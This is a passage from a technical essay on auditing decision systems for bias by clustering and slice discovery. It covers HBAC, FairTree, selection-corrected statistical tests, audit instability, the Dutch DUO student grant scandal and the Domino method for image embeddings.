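$B$ is the sum of the squared differences between each cluster's average and the overall average, each multiplied by the cluster's size. $W$ is the sum of the squared differences between each person's value and their cluster's average. Holstege and colleagues calculate the index on the bias metric, so a high value means outcomes are similar within clusters and different between them. They run HBAC with several minimum cluster sizes and keep the size with the highest average index over five rounds of cross-validation.

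In the example with 1,000 people, a minimum cluster size of 200 gives clusters A and B, with $B=15$, $W=145$ and an index of about 103. If lowering the minimum to 100 only splits cluster B into B1 and B2, then $B=30$, $W=130$ and the index is about 115. The auditor would pick 100 and find the 150 people at 60%.

Relying on the index can also hide a badly treated group if the group is small. Suppose 40 people in B have an adverse rate of 60% and the other 360 have a rate of about 32%. Separating the 40 lowers the index from 103 to about 62, because the extra cluster explains little of the overall variation. The auditor would therefore choose a larger minimum size, which would leave the 40 people in B. The index is a reasonable guide to the broad pattern of outcomes but a poor guide to whether a small minority is doing badly. An auditor who cares about small groups should also inspect the results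 at lower minimum sizes, although the rates for those groups will be less certain.

The choice of candidate sizes also limits how small a cluster can be. Holstege and colleagues tried none below 5,000 students in their main analysis, so no smaller group could have a cluster of its own.

### The open-source tool

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation, offers HBAC as a Python package and as a web application for people who don't program. The user supplies a table with one row per person, a column for each feature and a column for the bias metric. The software works with any system that makes yes/no decisions, because it needs only the decisions, not the model behind them.

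In their paper, Holstege and colleagues treat a high average on the metric as bad, but in the package's documentation a low score is bad, and users are instructed to record a harmful outcome, such as selection for a fraud check, as 0. An auditor who copies the paper's coding into the tool could mistake the best-treated cluster for the worst.

The documentation includes an example with three people, whose outcomes are 1, 0 and 0. The algorithm makes two clusters, with scores of 0.5 and −0.5. These scores are consistent with one cluster containing the two people with the highest incomes and the other containing the third person. The clusters' average outcomes are 0.5 and 0, so each score is the average inside the cluster minus the average outside it. The example uses unscaled income alongside age and number of cars, which would be a mistake in a real audit unless the software rescales the features.

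### Searching combinations of features directly

An auditor can skip clustering and search for conditions that single out badly treated people, such as "aged under 20 and in vocational education". The result is a slice, a coherent subset of the data on which a model performs worse than average. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) describes SliceFinder, an earlier framework that looks for statistically significant slices with large effects and few defining conditions. One version uses a decision tree, which repeatedly divides people by a single condition, so each person ends up in exactly one slice. The other searches a lattice of combinations of conditions, which takes more computation but allows slices to overlap, so the same person can count as both a young claimant and a recent mover.

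SliceFinder has to cut numerical features into bands, and badly chosen bands can hide a small slice. For example, if a system works poorly for people aged 18 to 20, a band of 18 to 35 might dilute the problem until nobody notices it. A faster successor, SliceLine, also assumes that features are categories. Debelak's FairTree avoids bands by considering every possible cut-off. In one version, it sorts people by a feature and tracks

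$$W(t) = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor nt\rfloor}\left(R_{(i)}-\bar R\right).$$

Here $R_{(i)}$ is the difference between the prediction and the truth for the $i$-th person in the sorted list, $\bar R$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these differences, and $t$ is the share of the list covered so far. If the system errs in the same way throughout the list, the sum stays near zero. If the sum moves far enough from zero, FairTree splits the data at the point where it is farthest away.

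The same calculation works on flags, such as those of the ten claimants from the first section. The rule flagged the four people with the fewest months at their address, so the average is 0.4 if a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0. When each person's value minus 0.4 is added up in order of months, the sum rises to 2.4 after claimant 4 and then falls back to zero. The split therefore goes between four and five months, where the rule has its threshold. K-means had put the border between five and 20 months because claimant 5 resembles the other recent movers, even though the rule did not flag claimant 5.

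FairTree also distinguishes consistent errors from erratic ones. An automated essay marker might give non-native speakers lower scores than they deserve, or it might mark some of them accurately and others almost at random. The second pattern could leave the average error at zero, so Debelak tests the spread of the errors separately. In simulations, both versions of FairTree had a satisfactory rate of false alarms, and the running-sum version detected real differences better.

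The main difficulty with direct search is the number of combinations. The Dutch student data have only three characteristics, with four, five and eight possible values, which makes 160 combinations, so an auditor could list the flag rate for each. With 20 features of five values each, there are about 95 trillion. Limiting slices to three conditions leaves fewer than 150,000 candidates, which a computer can handle, but it would miss a group that takes more than three conditions to identify. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) addresses the larger problem with subset scanning, a method for finding the subgroup whose risk a classifier most clearly over- or underestimates without checking every possible subgroup. The method can also penalise complicated subgroups to keep the result readable.

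Direct search is usually better when the data have a modest number of meaningful features and the auditor wants to know which conditions lead to bad outcomes. It produces a description that staff can act on, and it can isolate a small group that HBAC would merge with its neighbours. Clustering is more useful when many features each carry a little information, or when individual features have no meaning on their own, as with text embeddings. A clustering algorithm can group people who are broadly alike even if no short list of conditions describes them.

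The choice also depends on whether the auditor wants to understand the system's behaviour or find a demographic group. Among the ten claimants, the direct search recovers the rule perfectly, but the gap between its two slices is 100 points, compared with 80 for k-means and an actual gap of 40 between groups A and B. The direct search therefore describes the rule more accurately than k-means but overestimates the group gap by more. A search that selects for bad outcomes tends to exaggerate the group gap because it picks out the people the system treats badly, whatever group they belong to.

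A cluster also takes more work to interpret than a slice. Muhammad used charts to compare the average features of the worst cluster with those of everyone else, and Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya needed their explanatory model. According to the computer science bibliography dblp, they later published tree-based methods for the same task, including *A bias detection tree approach for detecting disparities in a recommendation model's errors* (2023). An auditor can also form clusters with HBAC and then fit a small decision tree to predict who belongs to the worst one. The tree's conditions roughly describe the cluster, and its mistakes show how many people that description leaves out or wrongly includes.

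## Testing whether a difference between clusters is more than chance

Some clusters will have worse outcomes than others even if the system treats everyone alike. Suppose a system flags 20% of people at random, and an auditor divides 1,000 of them into ten clusters of 100. The clusters' flag rates will vary around 20% with a standard deviation of four percentage points, and the highest of the ten will average about 26%. An auditor who looks for the worst cluster will therefore typically find a gap of about seven points between it and the other nine combined, even though the flags are random.

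Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated it by picking the highest-scoring of several candidates that did not really differ and calculating an ordinary 90% confidence interval for the winner. The interval contained the true value in fewer than 1% of 2,000 datasets. They also tried regression trees, which use outcomes to divide people into regions, much like the direct-search methods in the previous section. When there were no real differences, the 90% intervals for the regions contained the true value only 36% of the time. When the real differences were large, both kinds of interval contained it about 90% of the time, because the search then found much the same winner or regions regardless of noise. The danger is therefore greatest when true disparities are small or absent.

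### Sample splitting

The usual remedy is sample splitting. The auditor forms clusters using one part of the data, assigns the people in the other part to those clusters, and measures the gaps only among those people. If a cluster looked bad only by chance in the first part, there is no reason to expect it to look bad in the second.

Holstege and colleagues checked this on 1,000 synthetic datasets, each with 1,000 people, two features and five equally large clusters that overlapped heavily. In one scenario, the bias metric had the same expected value in every cluster. HBAC still produced substantial gaps among the people whose data had formed the clusters, but the gaps disappeared among the people held back for testing. In the other scenario, the expected value rose in equal steps from −1 in one cluster to 1 in another. Those gaps also appeared among the held-back people, although the chance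 of detecting them was slightly lower. The researchers did not test more complicated relationships between clusters and outcomes, or data with few people relative to the number of features.

The paper attributes the spurious gaps to the algorithm, which it says selects clusters to maximise differences in the bias metric. But the algorithm as printed barely does this, so much of the effect probably comes from ranking the clusters by outcome afterwards.

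An auditor who forms clusters without using outcomes can validly test them on the same people, with a correction for the number of clusters. But outcomes usually influence the clustering in some way. Holstege and colleagues use them to choose the minimum cluster size, and an auditor might try several sets of features and keep the one with the most striking result. Sample splitting keeps such choices from biasing the test, provided that the auditor makes all of them before looking at the test data. It does not fix the problem in Amsterdam's version of HBAC, because that version clusters people partly by the system's errors.

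### The tests and the correction for several clusters

For each cluster, Holstege and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the average bias metric is the same inside the cluster as outside it. They use Pearson's chi-squared test for a yes/no metric and a two-sample t-test for a continuous one. Suppose a cluster has $n_1$ people and an adverse rate of $p_1$, the other $n_0$ people have a rate of $p_0$, and the overall rate is $p$. The chi-squared statistic is then the square of

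$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)}}.$$

The denominator is the typical size of a chance difference. The t-test likewise divides a difference in averages by its standard error. Both tests give a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as significant.

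Testing several clusters raises the probability of at least one false alarm. With five independent tests at the 5% level, that probability is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the five clusters would need a p-value below 1%. The number should include every test the auditor ran, so three bias metrics on five clusters make 15 tests. In the simulations without real differences, the share of datasets with at least one false alarm was far above 5% before the correction and no higher than 5% after it. But the correction also made HBAC less likely to detect real differences.

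The correction does not replace sample splitting. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a contest with one truly superior candidate and applied the Bonferroni correction to 90% intervals. The winner's interval contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won by chance. An auditor who relied on the correction alone would be most overconfident after picking the wrong cluster. It is safer to identify the worst cluster on the first part of the data and estimate its gap on the second.

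### Small clusters

Suppose an auditor holds back a fifth of a dataset, or 10,000 people, and 100 of them belong to one cluster. The system flags 30% of the cluster and 20% of everyone else. The formula gives a $z$ of about 2.5 and a p-value of about 1.3%. The difference would be significant if it were the only one tested, but not after a correction for five clusters.

A 99% confidence interval, which matches the corrected threshold, runs from about −2 to 22 points. The data are compatible with both no gap and a very large one, so the result is not evidence of equal treatment. If the true rates are 30% and 20%, a test on 100 members has roughly a 70% chance of detecting the gap without the correction and less than a 50% chance with it. Raising this chance, called the power of the test, to 80% with the correction would take about 200 members.

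Part of the problem is that the auditor held back so few people. The full dataset contains about 500 members of this cluster, so holding back half the data would have put about 250 of them in the test, and the same rates would have given a $z$ of 3.9. But fewer people would have been left for forming the clusters. In simulations with regression trees, Neufeld and colleagues found that using more of the data to find regions made them match the true regions better but also widened the confidence intervals.

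Some groups are too small to test at all. If a system refuses 40% of applicants, three applicants will all be refused by chance 6.4% of the time, so even three refusals in a group of three aren't significant at the 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits and calls the range below them the "no-power" zone. At a 40% refusal rate, a group of ten needs eight refusals before the test indicates unfairness. For groups of fewer than 30, the method switches to a Bayesian test, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* also describes. This test simulates plausible values of the disparity given the few cases available. It measures the uncertainty in a small group more accurately than the usual approximation, but it can't make up for having so few cases.

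Very large clusters have the opposite problem, because even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 20,000 people in a cluster and 80,000 outside it, a gap of one point (21% against 20%) gives a $z$ of about 3.1, which is still easily significant after correcting for five clusters. The p-value does not measure whether a one-point gap is large enough to matter.

### Testing whether the clusters are distinct kinds of people

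An auditor may also want to claim that the members of the worst cluster differ from everyone else, for example that they are younger or moved more recently. An ordinary test is almost useless here, because the algorithm used those features to form the clusters. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, give an example in which k-means must divide two real groups into three clusters, so it cuts one group in half. The halves have very different averages in the sample, although their members come from the same population. Across their simulations, an ordinary test wrongly found a difference between such clusters in 85% to 100% of cases.

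Sample splitting doesn't solve this problem. If k-means puts the border between two clusters at 20 months at an address, the auditor will use the same border to assign new people to clusters. The new people on either side will differ in months at their address even if there are no natural groups. Testing flag rates avoids this circularity because the flags aren't used to assign people to clusters.

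Chen and Gao's solution is to redraw the members' features repeatedly, keeping the overall average and the way the features vary together, and to use only the redraws in which the algorithm finds the same two clusters. The p-value is the share of those redraws in which the clusters are at least as far apart as in the real data. Earlier tests of this type assumed that the auditor knew how the features vary together, or relied on an estimate that could weaken the test. Chen and Gao's test still assumes normally distributed features, so it would not suit a table of categories like the Dutch student data.

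Data thinning splits each recorded value into two independent parts instead of splitting the people. Neufeld and colleagues explain that it works for several common distributions but is impossible for a single yes/no value, which is what most bias metrics record. Ordinary sample splitting remains the simplest valid way to test whether the system treats one cluster worse, which is the central question of an audit. The newer tests matter if the auditor also wants to claim that the cluster is a natural group and not an arbitrary division of a continuum.

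### The permutation test

A real gap in a model's predictions can still come from noise, because the model may have learned accidental patterns in its training data. Holstege and colleagues simulated true outcomes as coin tosses, unrelated to people's features, and fitted a logistic regression to predict them. The model's predictions still varied slightly with those features, and therefore between clusters. The t-test often found a significant difference, even on held-out data.

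They recommend a permutation test for auditors who want to exclude such differences. It adapts an idea from Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, who shuffled the labels in a dataset to check whether a classifier had found real structure. An auditor would shuffle the true outcomes among people, refit the model, record the cluster gap in its predictions, and repeat this, say, 1,000 times. If $G$ is the real gap and $G_b$ is the gap after shuffle $b$ of $B$, the p-value is

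$$\frac{1+\#\{b: |G_b| \ge |G|\}}{1+B}.$$

In the simulations, this test avoided the t-test's frequent false alarms. The choice of test mattered less when the bias metric was accuracy, for which the t-test was not very likely to find a spurious difference.

The t-test checks whether predictions differ between clusters, while the permutation test checks whether they differ by more than those of a model trained on meaningless outcomes. Holstege and colleagues leave the choice to the user. The t-test seems more relevant to an audit of indirect discrimination, because the predictions in the simulation did differ, and someone a model flags because of an accidental pattern still has to go through the check. A non-significant permutation test therefore doesn't rule out indirect discrimination.

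An outside auditor often cannot run this test, because refitting the model requires the training data, the true outcomes and the training code. The table an auditor uploads to Algorithm Audit's HBAC tool is not enough. The organisation could refit the model itself and hand over the predictions from each shuffle, but the auditor would have to trust that it did so correctly. Nobody could realistically retrain a large language model 1,000 times. The test also does not apply to a rule-based system like the Dutch one, because it has no fitted model.

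An auditor without access to the model can shuffle the system's decisions among people, rerun the whole cluster search on each shuffled dataset, and record the largest gap each time. This shows how large a gap the search tends to find by chance, including the effect of trying several minimum cluster sizes. However, shuffling removes every link between features and decisions, so a small p-value shows only that some link exists, which is true of almost any working system. It does not establish that the worst cluster in particular is badly treated.

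### Clusters that change from run to run

All these tests take one set of clusters as given, but another random seed or sample of people can produce a different set, as Wilms and colleagues found with their 47 results for the same loan applicants. Even if the clusters stay the same, their ranking can change with the sample. If the true adverse rates of two clusters are 30% and 28%, and an auditor samples 100 people from each, the 28% cluster will have the higher adverse rate in the sample more than a third of the time.

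Tomar measured this kind of instability in audits with complete demographic labels, using American census survey data for four prediction tasks, such as predicting income. The audits compared accuracy across subgroups defined by race and sex. When Tomar reran an audit of an ordinary model, the worst-off subgroup changed in 58.4% of cases. A typical audit had about 12 subgroups, so picking one at random each time would have changed the result in about 92% of cases. The audits therefore provided information about which subgroup was worst off, but a single run was unreliable.

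Each audit also recommended one of five training methods, four of which aimed to reduce disparities. Hiding some or all of the demographic labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with all labels changed it in 53.8%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the reruns also drew different people from the survey, while the audits with hidden labels kept the same people. More importantly, Tomar hid the labels only from the training methods and still used them to measure disparities and choose between methods. The result is therefore evidence that audits are noisy, but not that an auditor can measure group gaps without labels. A clustering audit is probably even less stable, because the membership of its groups can change as well as their ranking.

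Some audits are more stable than this. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reran a bias-correction procedure for a vendor's early warning system with 20 random seeds. The correction for age changed 86 predictions in 19 runs and 87 in the other, and the results for gender and residency were the same in every run. But only the random element in the fitting procedure changed between runs. The groups were fixed, and most had thousands of members.

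Running a model with less precise arithmetic, as companies do to save computing costs, can also change an audit's verdicts. Zhang and Chu (2026) tested this in *Same Model, Different People*. For three of the models, the less precise arithmetic changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose margin of error included the pass mark, and none of the other 43. This suggests that an auditor should be most suspicious of verdicts that were already statistically uncertain.

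Auditors can measure how stable clusters are by repeating the clustering with new seeds and resampled data. The adjusted Rand index compares two clusterings by checking which pairs of people each one groups together. It equals 1 for identical clusterings and averages about 0 for unrelated ones. Auditors can also count how often each person lands in the worst cluster, since some people may land there consistently even if others move in and out. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) proposes a related measure, Audit Volatility, for audits that compare each person with similar people. It estimates how much the result changes on average when small disturbances to the features alter who counts as similar. With any of these measures, auditors should not pick the run with the largest gap, because that would bring back the winner's curse.

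### What an audit report should disclose

Tomar proposes nine disclosures for fairness audits. Two of them deal directly with instability: how much the results change between reruns with complete labels, and which subgroup is worst off, together with how often that changes. A rerun costs little and requires no new demographic data. Zhang and Chu add that auditors should declare their groups and tests before scoring anyone, and should report variation between technical configurations separately from sampling error. For a clustering audit, these proposals and the statistical problems above suggest reporting:

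- the features, scaling, seeds and minimum cluster sizes that the auditor tried, including those that produced nothing interesting;
- how the auditor split the data, and how many tests the correction covers;
- the size of each cluster in the test data, and its gap with a confidence interval;
- how often the worst cluster changed between reruns, and how many people stayed in it;
- the smallest gap that the test would probably have detected in each cluster.

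The last item helps readers judge how much weight to give a negative result. For the cluster of 100 people above, the smallest gap the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting is about 14 points, so an audit that found nothing there could easily have missed a 10-point gap.

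## The audit of the Dutch student grant checks

The Dutch student grant checks are a rare case in which researchers could compare the results of a clustering audit with official statistics on people's backgrounds. The Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) pays a grant to students who live away from their parents, and some students claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to June 2023, DUO looked for these students in four steps. First, it used a rule to give each recipient a risk score based on type of education, age and distance from the parental address. Second, staff reviewed the resulting list and decided whom to check. Third, an outside firm visited the student's address or questioned neighbours. Fourth, DUO decided whether to reclaim the money and impose a fine. More than 350,000 students were scored over those years.

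The checks became a scandal in June 2023, when the Higher Education Press Agency, Investico, NOS op 3 and the newspaper Trouw revealed that DUO had mainly targeted students with a migration background, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*. The education minister immediately stopped the use of the rule, and DUO switched to random checks. In March 2024, after a study by the consultancy PwC, the government apologised for indirect discrimination. Official figures on students' backgrounds did not yet exist, and Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* describes the evidence up to then as based on surnames and estimates.

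In November 2024 the education ministry announced that it would cancel every fine and repayment order from the old selection process (Ministerie van OCW, 2024). A court had just overturned one such decision because the discriminatory selection made the evidence from the home visit unlawful. The ministry set aside €61 million, with just over €47 million to reverse the decisions and €14 million to run the operation. It accepted that some students who had cheated would also get their money back.

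In April 2026 Ministerie van OCW (2026) accepted liability for the harm caused and reserved another €80 million, about half of it for administration. By its count, DUO selected nearly 25,000 students for a home visit between 2012 and 2023 and penalised about 10,000. The penalised students can accept €2,000 plus interest or ask for an individual assessment, and students who were visited but not penalised will be offered €500.

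### One student's score

Holstege and colleagues published the scoring rule in full:

$$\text{score} = R_1 \times (R_2 + R_3).$$

$R_1$ depends on the type of education. It is 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education (MBO 1–2), 1.1 for the higher levels (MBO 3–4), 1.0 for higher professional education (HBO) and 0.8 for university. $R_2$ depends on age and distance from the parents, and ranges from 5 to 120. $R_3$ adds as many as 30 points for some students over 20, depending on their age when they registered at their own address and their age in the municipal records. It is zero for most combinations in the published table.

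Take a student aged 23 in MBO 1–2 who lives 3 km from their parents and has an $R_3$ of zero. The table gives an $R_2$ of 55, so the score is 1.2 × 55 = 66. DUO treated scores of 60 or more as high risk. Changing one characteristic at a time gives these results:

| Student | Score | Risk category |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 23, MBO 1–2, 3 km from parents | 66 | high |
| Same, but at university | 44 | medium |
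| Same, but aged 18 | 102 | very high |
| Same, but aged 25 | 54 | medium |
| Same, but 30 km from parents | 18 | very low |

Distance had the largest effect. Every student with the same postcode as their parents was high risk, whatever their age or education, and no student who lived more than 20 km from their parents could reach 60 points. When $R_3$ was zero, exactly half of the 160 combinations of education, age and known distance were high risk.

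### What the clustering found

Holstege and colleagues ran their main analysis on data from 2014, the last year in which new students at all levels could get the grant. Of the 248,649 recipients, they left out 34,050 whom DUO had put in an "unknown" risk category, for example because it did not know how far away their parents lived. They gave HBAC the remaining 214,599 students' education, age and distance from their parents, formed the clusters on 80% of the data and tested the differences on the other 20%.

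The bias metric was whether the rule had classified a student as high risk. A measure of wrongful suspicion would have been more informative, but DUO knew whether the grant was justified only for the 3,179 students its staff had reviewed. Staff had not picked most of these students at random, so an error rate based on them would partly have reflected the staff's choices.

The algorithm produced three clusters:

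| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 (26.3%) | 123,203 (57.4%) | 35,042 (16.3%) |
| High risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated share with a non-European migration background | 10% | 17% | 41% |
| Education | all university | more HBO than average | more vocational than average |
| Distance from parents | typically far | slightly more often 20–50 km | closer than average |

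In the test data, 49.5% of students in cluster 3 were high risk, compared with 14.0% of all other students, a cluster gap of 35.5 percentage points. The high-risk share in cluster 1 was 22.2 points lower than among the rest. In cluster 2 it was only two points lower, but this difference is statistically significant because the test data included 24,650 students from that cluster.

The sizes and rates in the table imply that cluster 3, the worst cluster, contained about 17,500 high-risk students and cluster 2 about 23,400. An auditor who investigated only cluster 3 would have missed more than half of the students the rule flagged as high-risk.

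The researchers repeated the analysis on data from 2019. By then most recipients were in vocational education, because the grant had ended for new HBO and university students in 2015. After the same exclusion, 38,976 of the 50,233 recipients remained, and HBAC divided them into two clusters. In one, 46% were high risk, 96% were in vocational education and an estimated 36% had a non-European migration background. The other consisted entirely of HBO students over 21, of whom 17% were high risk and an estimated 14% had a non-European background.

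The rates in the test data were 46.34% and 17.29%, so the cluster gap in 2019 was 29.05 points. The paper gives the gap as 22.19, which is the figure for cluster 1 in 2014 and presumably a copying error. The worse cluster also contained 74% of the students in the test data, so it described the typical recipient more than a minority treated unusually badly.

An earlier run on the 2014 data gave a different worst cluster. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report commissioned by DUO, describes a run of HBAC on the same 214,599 students with a minimum cluster size of 25,000. It also produced three clusters, with high-risk rates of 3%, 21% and 53%. But the worst one consisted entirely of MBO 3–4 students and so left out everyone in MBO 1–2, although the rule gave them the highest education factor and 63.3% of them had a non-European migration background. The two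 runs' rates look almost the same, so comparing only the rates would not reveal this difference.

### Checking the clusters against official statistics

In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, gave DUO the data it had requested on the origins of grant recipients. In these data, students have a non-European migration background if they or at least one of their parents were born outside Europe. Grandchildren of migrants count as being of Dutch origin. The effects varied within this broad category. Computable, reporting on the Dutch data protection authority's investigation, mentions students with Turkish, Moroccan and Antillean backgrounds as especially affected.

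The statistics office supplied only totals for groups of students. It rounded them to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. But it did so for every combination of education, age and distance, which is what made the comparison possible. If combination $c$ has $n_c$ students and a share $s_c$ of them have a non-European background, the share in cluster $k$ is

$$\hat{s}_k = \frac{\sum_{c \in k} n_c s_c}{\sum_{c \in k} n_c}.$$

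For example, if a cluster has 900 students from a combination with a share of 40% and 100 from one with a share of 10%, its overall share is 37%.

This calculation is close to a count, although Holstege and colleagues call their figures estimates. Students with the same three characteristics always end up in the same cluster, so no guess is needed about how they are spread over clusters. If the researchers had also clustered on the student's city, for example, students with the same combination of the three characteristics could have been split between two clusters, and the researchers would have had to assume that the share was the same in both parts.

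Rounding changes each published number by at most five, which hardly matters for clusters of 35,000 students or more but would matter for a small cluster spread over many rare combinations. For example, if a combination has 14 students, six of them with a non-European background, the published total is 10 and the six do not appear.

Few auditors can repeat this check. Holstege and colleagues note that Dutch public bodies can sometimes get such statistics on request, but private organisations cannot.

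### The gap between the groups themselves

Algorithm Audit had already used the official statistics to compare the groups without clustering. In 2014 the rule classified students with a non-European migration background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. The published totals imply a rate of about 28% for students with a non-European background and 14% for all other students. Both rates include students in the "unknown" category, who could not be high risk. The clustering audit excluded these students, and excluding them here gives rates of about 37% and 16%, a group gap of 21 points. The cluster gap of 35.5 points had the right direction but greatly overestimated the group gap.

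Excluding the "unknown" students matters even more in 2019. Students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to be high risk that year, so the overall disparity had reversed. Yet among students with a known risk category, the totals imply that about 48% of those with a non-European background were high risk, compared with 34% of the others.

The explanation is that DUO could not locate some students' parents. About 71% of the 11,260 "unknown" students in 2019 had a non-European background. Many were migrants, including refugees, whose parents often had no known address in the Dutch records. Students born in the Netherlands to non-European migrants were over-represented in the high-risk categories in both years. Counting everyone is reasonable for measuring how the rule affected the whole group, since "unknown" students were rarely checked. But the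 resulting average hides how the rule affected the migrants' Dutch-born children. The clustering audit could not have revealed these opposite effects, because it excluded the "unknown" students from its data.

Most of the disparity in who received a check arose after the rule was applied. In 2014 staff selected 2,810 students. Those with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin, and 5.5 times as likely among high-risk students. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It identified work instructions, such as one that excluded student houses from home visits, as a possible cause, but did not investigate further.

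A clustering audit that uses "high risk" as its metric cannot detect any of this. The auditor could have used selection by staff as the metric instead. But staff considered factors other than the three recorded features, such as whether a student was registered with relatives and how many people lived at the address. Clusters based only on the three features might therefore have shown only part of the problem.

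### How much the clusters added

The large cluster gap is weak evidence for the method, because Holstege and colleagues clustered students by the same three characteristics the rule used. The rule gave high scores to vocational students and to those living near their parents. Any clustering that separated these students from university students living far from their parents was bound to find a gap.

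The informative result is that 41% of students in the worst cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 10% in the best. Nothing in the scoring table implies this difference. However, the percentages came from Statistics Netherlands, not from the clustering. Without them, an auditor would have known only that the worst cluster consisted mostly of vocational students who lived near their parents.

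Such an auditor could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from the students' ages. The worst cluster contained more students aged 15 to 18 and 25 to 50 than average. In the 2014 statistics, the share of students with a non-European background was roughly the same in each age band up to 22, but reached 43.2% among those aged 25 to 50. The rule gave older students lower scores, so its use of age, taken alone, favoured students with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit therefore calls age an inverse proxy, but found that its effect did not cancel out the effects of education and distance.

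Distance from the parents' home was also a proxy for a non-European background among some students, but barely among others. Among MBO 1–2 students, 57.5% of those living within a kilometre of their parents had a non-European background, as did 53.5% of those living more than 50 km away. Among university students living more than 50 km away, the share was 9.5%. A list of a cluster's common features does not show such patterns, so an expert cannot use it to tell which feature links the cluster to a protected group.

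The researchers also knew about the disparity in advance, because the government had already apologised and Algorithm Audit, where several of them worked, had measured it. The study is therefore a useful check that HBAC can produce clusters that correspond to a known disparity. It does not show how often analysts would identify the right group in a new case or suspect discrimination where there was none. A harder test would give analysts clusters from several systems, some of them fair, and then compare their guesses with official statistics.

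### What experts had to establish

Holstege and colleagues offer the clusters only as a starting point for human experts. In the Dutch case, the experts would first have to connect the cluster to a protected attribute, because Dutch equal treatment law does not cover type of education. The government confirmed this in answers to members of parliament, published by the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2024), but added that education type was not a justified criterion for selecting students.

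DUO's justification for its criteria depended on whether they predicted misuse, and clusters contain no information about that. DUO had checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017. According to Ministerie van OCW, these showed that age and education did not predict misuse well enough. Distance predicted it to some extent, but only at certain distances and only for HBO and university students. DUO therefore had no good defence for giving vocational students higher scores. Without the random samples, the experts would have had to rely on the ordinary checks, whose results are much harder to interpret.

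Those results seem at first to support DUO. In 2014, 86.3% of the students whom DUO found to be misusing the grant had a non-European background. Algorithm Audit attributes this largely to excessive checking of that group, since more checks lead to more findings. But more checks explain only the number of findings, not the share of visits that found misuse. The published totals imply that this share was about 60% for students with a non-European background and about 17% for others.

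That difference could reflect real differences in misuse, stronger grounds for suspicion in the cases staff picked from one group, or inspectors interpreting similar evidence differently. Algorithm Audit could not examine bias in the visits, and the random samples were too small to show whether misuse differed between the groups. The government did not need to settle the question before cancelling the penalties, because its legal case was based on the unjustified selection of students, not on how many had cheated.

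The ministry still wants to use risk-based checks. It has promised to test the proposed criteria for correlation with migration background before using them, and to have independent experts assess the new algorithm. As of April 2026, DUO and the ministry were still developing the new process.

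## Clustering images and text by their learned features

The Dutch audit could cluster students because DUO held three characteristics for each student. A hospital that wants to audit a model for reading X-rays may have only the images, so it has to cluster their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the images). Researchers use the term "slice discovery" for the search for subsets of such data on which a model performs poorly.

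*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how some models learned to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays by relying on the chest drain used to treat them. These models often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who are generally still waiting for treatment. Hospitals may not record whether a drain is visible in an X-ray, so an audit of their tabular records would not find this problem.

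### Domino step by step

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues propose, needs an embedding, the model's prediction and the true label for each item. It works as follows:

1. Embed each item with a network trained on pairs of inputs and text. For ordinary photographs this is CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images to place an image near text that describes it.
2. If the embedding has more than 256 numbers, reduce it to 128 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the items vary most.
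3. Fit a mixture model with 25 slices.
4. Keep the slices in which the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of true labels.
5. Describe each slice by finding the phrase whose text embedding best matches what sets the slice apart from its most common class.

K-means puts each item in exactly one cluster, while a mixture model gives each item a probability of belonging to each slice. In Domino, every slice $S_j$ has a size, a centre and spread among the embeddings, and a typical mix of labels and predictions. The algorithm adjusts all of these to maximise

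$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

where $z_i$ is the item's embedding, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat y_i$ the prediction. Without the last two factors, this would be ordinary clustering by similarity. With them, items tend to end up together if they look alike and the model made the same kind of mistake on them.

The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the labels and predictions count. Suppose an X-ray could belong to either of two equally large slices, and its embedding is four times as likely under slice A as under slice B. The model predicted "ill", as it did for 30% of A and 60% of B. If we ignore the true label, the odds in favour of A are $4 \times (0.3/0.6)^{\gamma}$. The odds are 4 to 1 for A when $\gamma$ is 0, equal when $\gamma$ is 2, and 256 to 1 for B when $\gamma$ is 10.

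Eyuboglu and colleagues used a $\gamma$ of 10. They advise lowering it if the slices look incoherent and raising it if the model does no worse in them than elsewhere. A value of 10 is less extreme than the example suggests, because with 128 dimensions two slices usually differ in similarity by far more than four to one. Eyuboglu and colleagues also considered adding each item's error to its embedding as an extra number, but found that this often failed, probably because the other dimensions outweighed the error.

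Comparing the mix of predictions in a slice with the mix of labels could miss errors that cancel out. If a slice has 50 ill and 50 healthy patients and the model is wrong about all of them, it still predicts 50 of each, so the difference is zero. A high $\gamma$ makes such a slice unlikely because it tends to put the two kinds of mistake in different slices.

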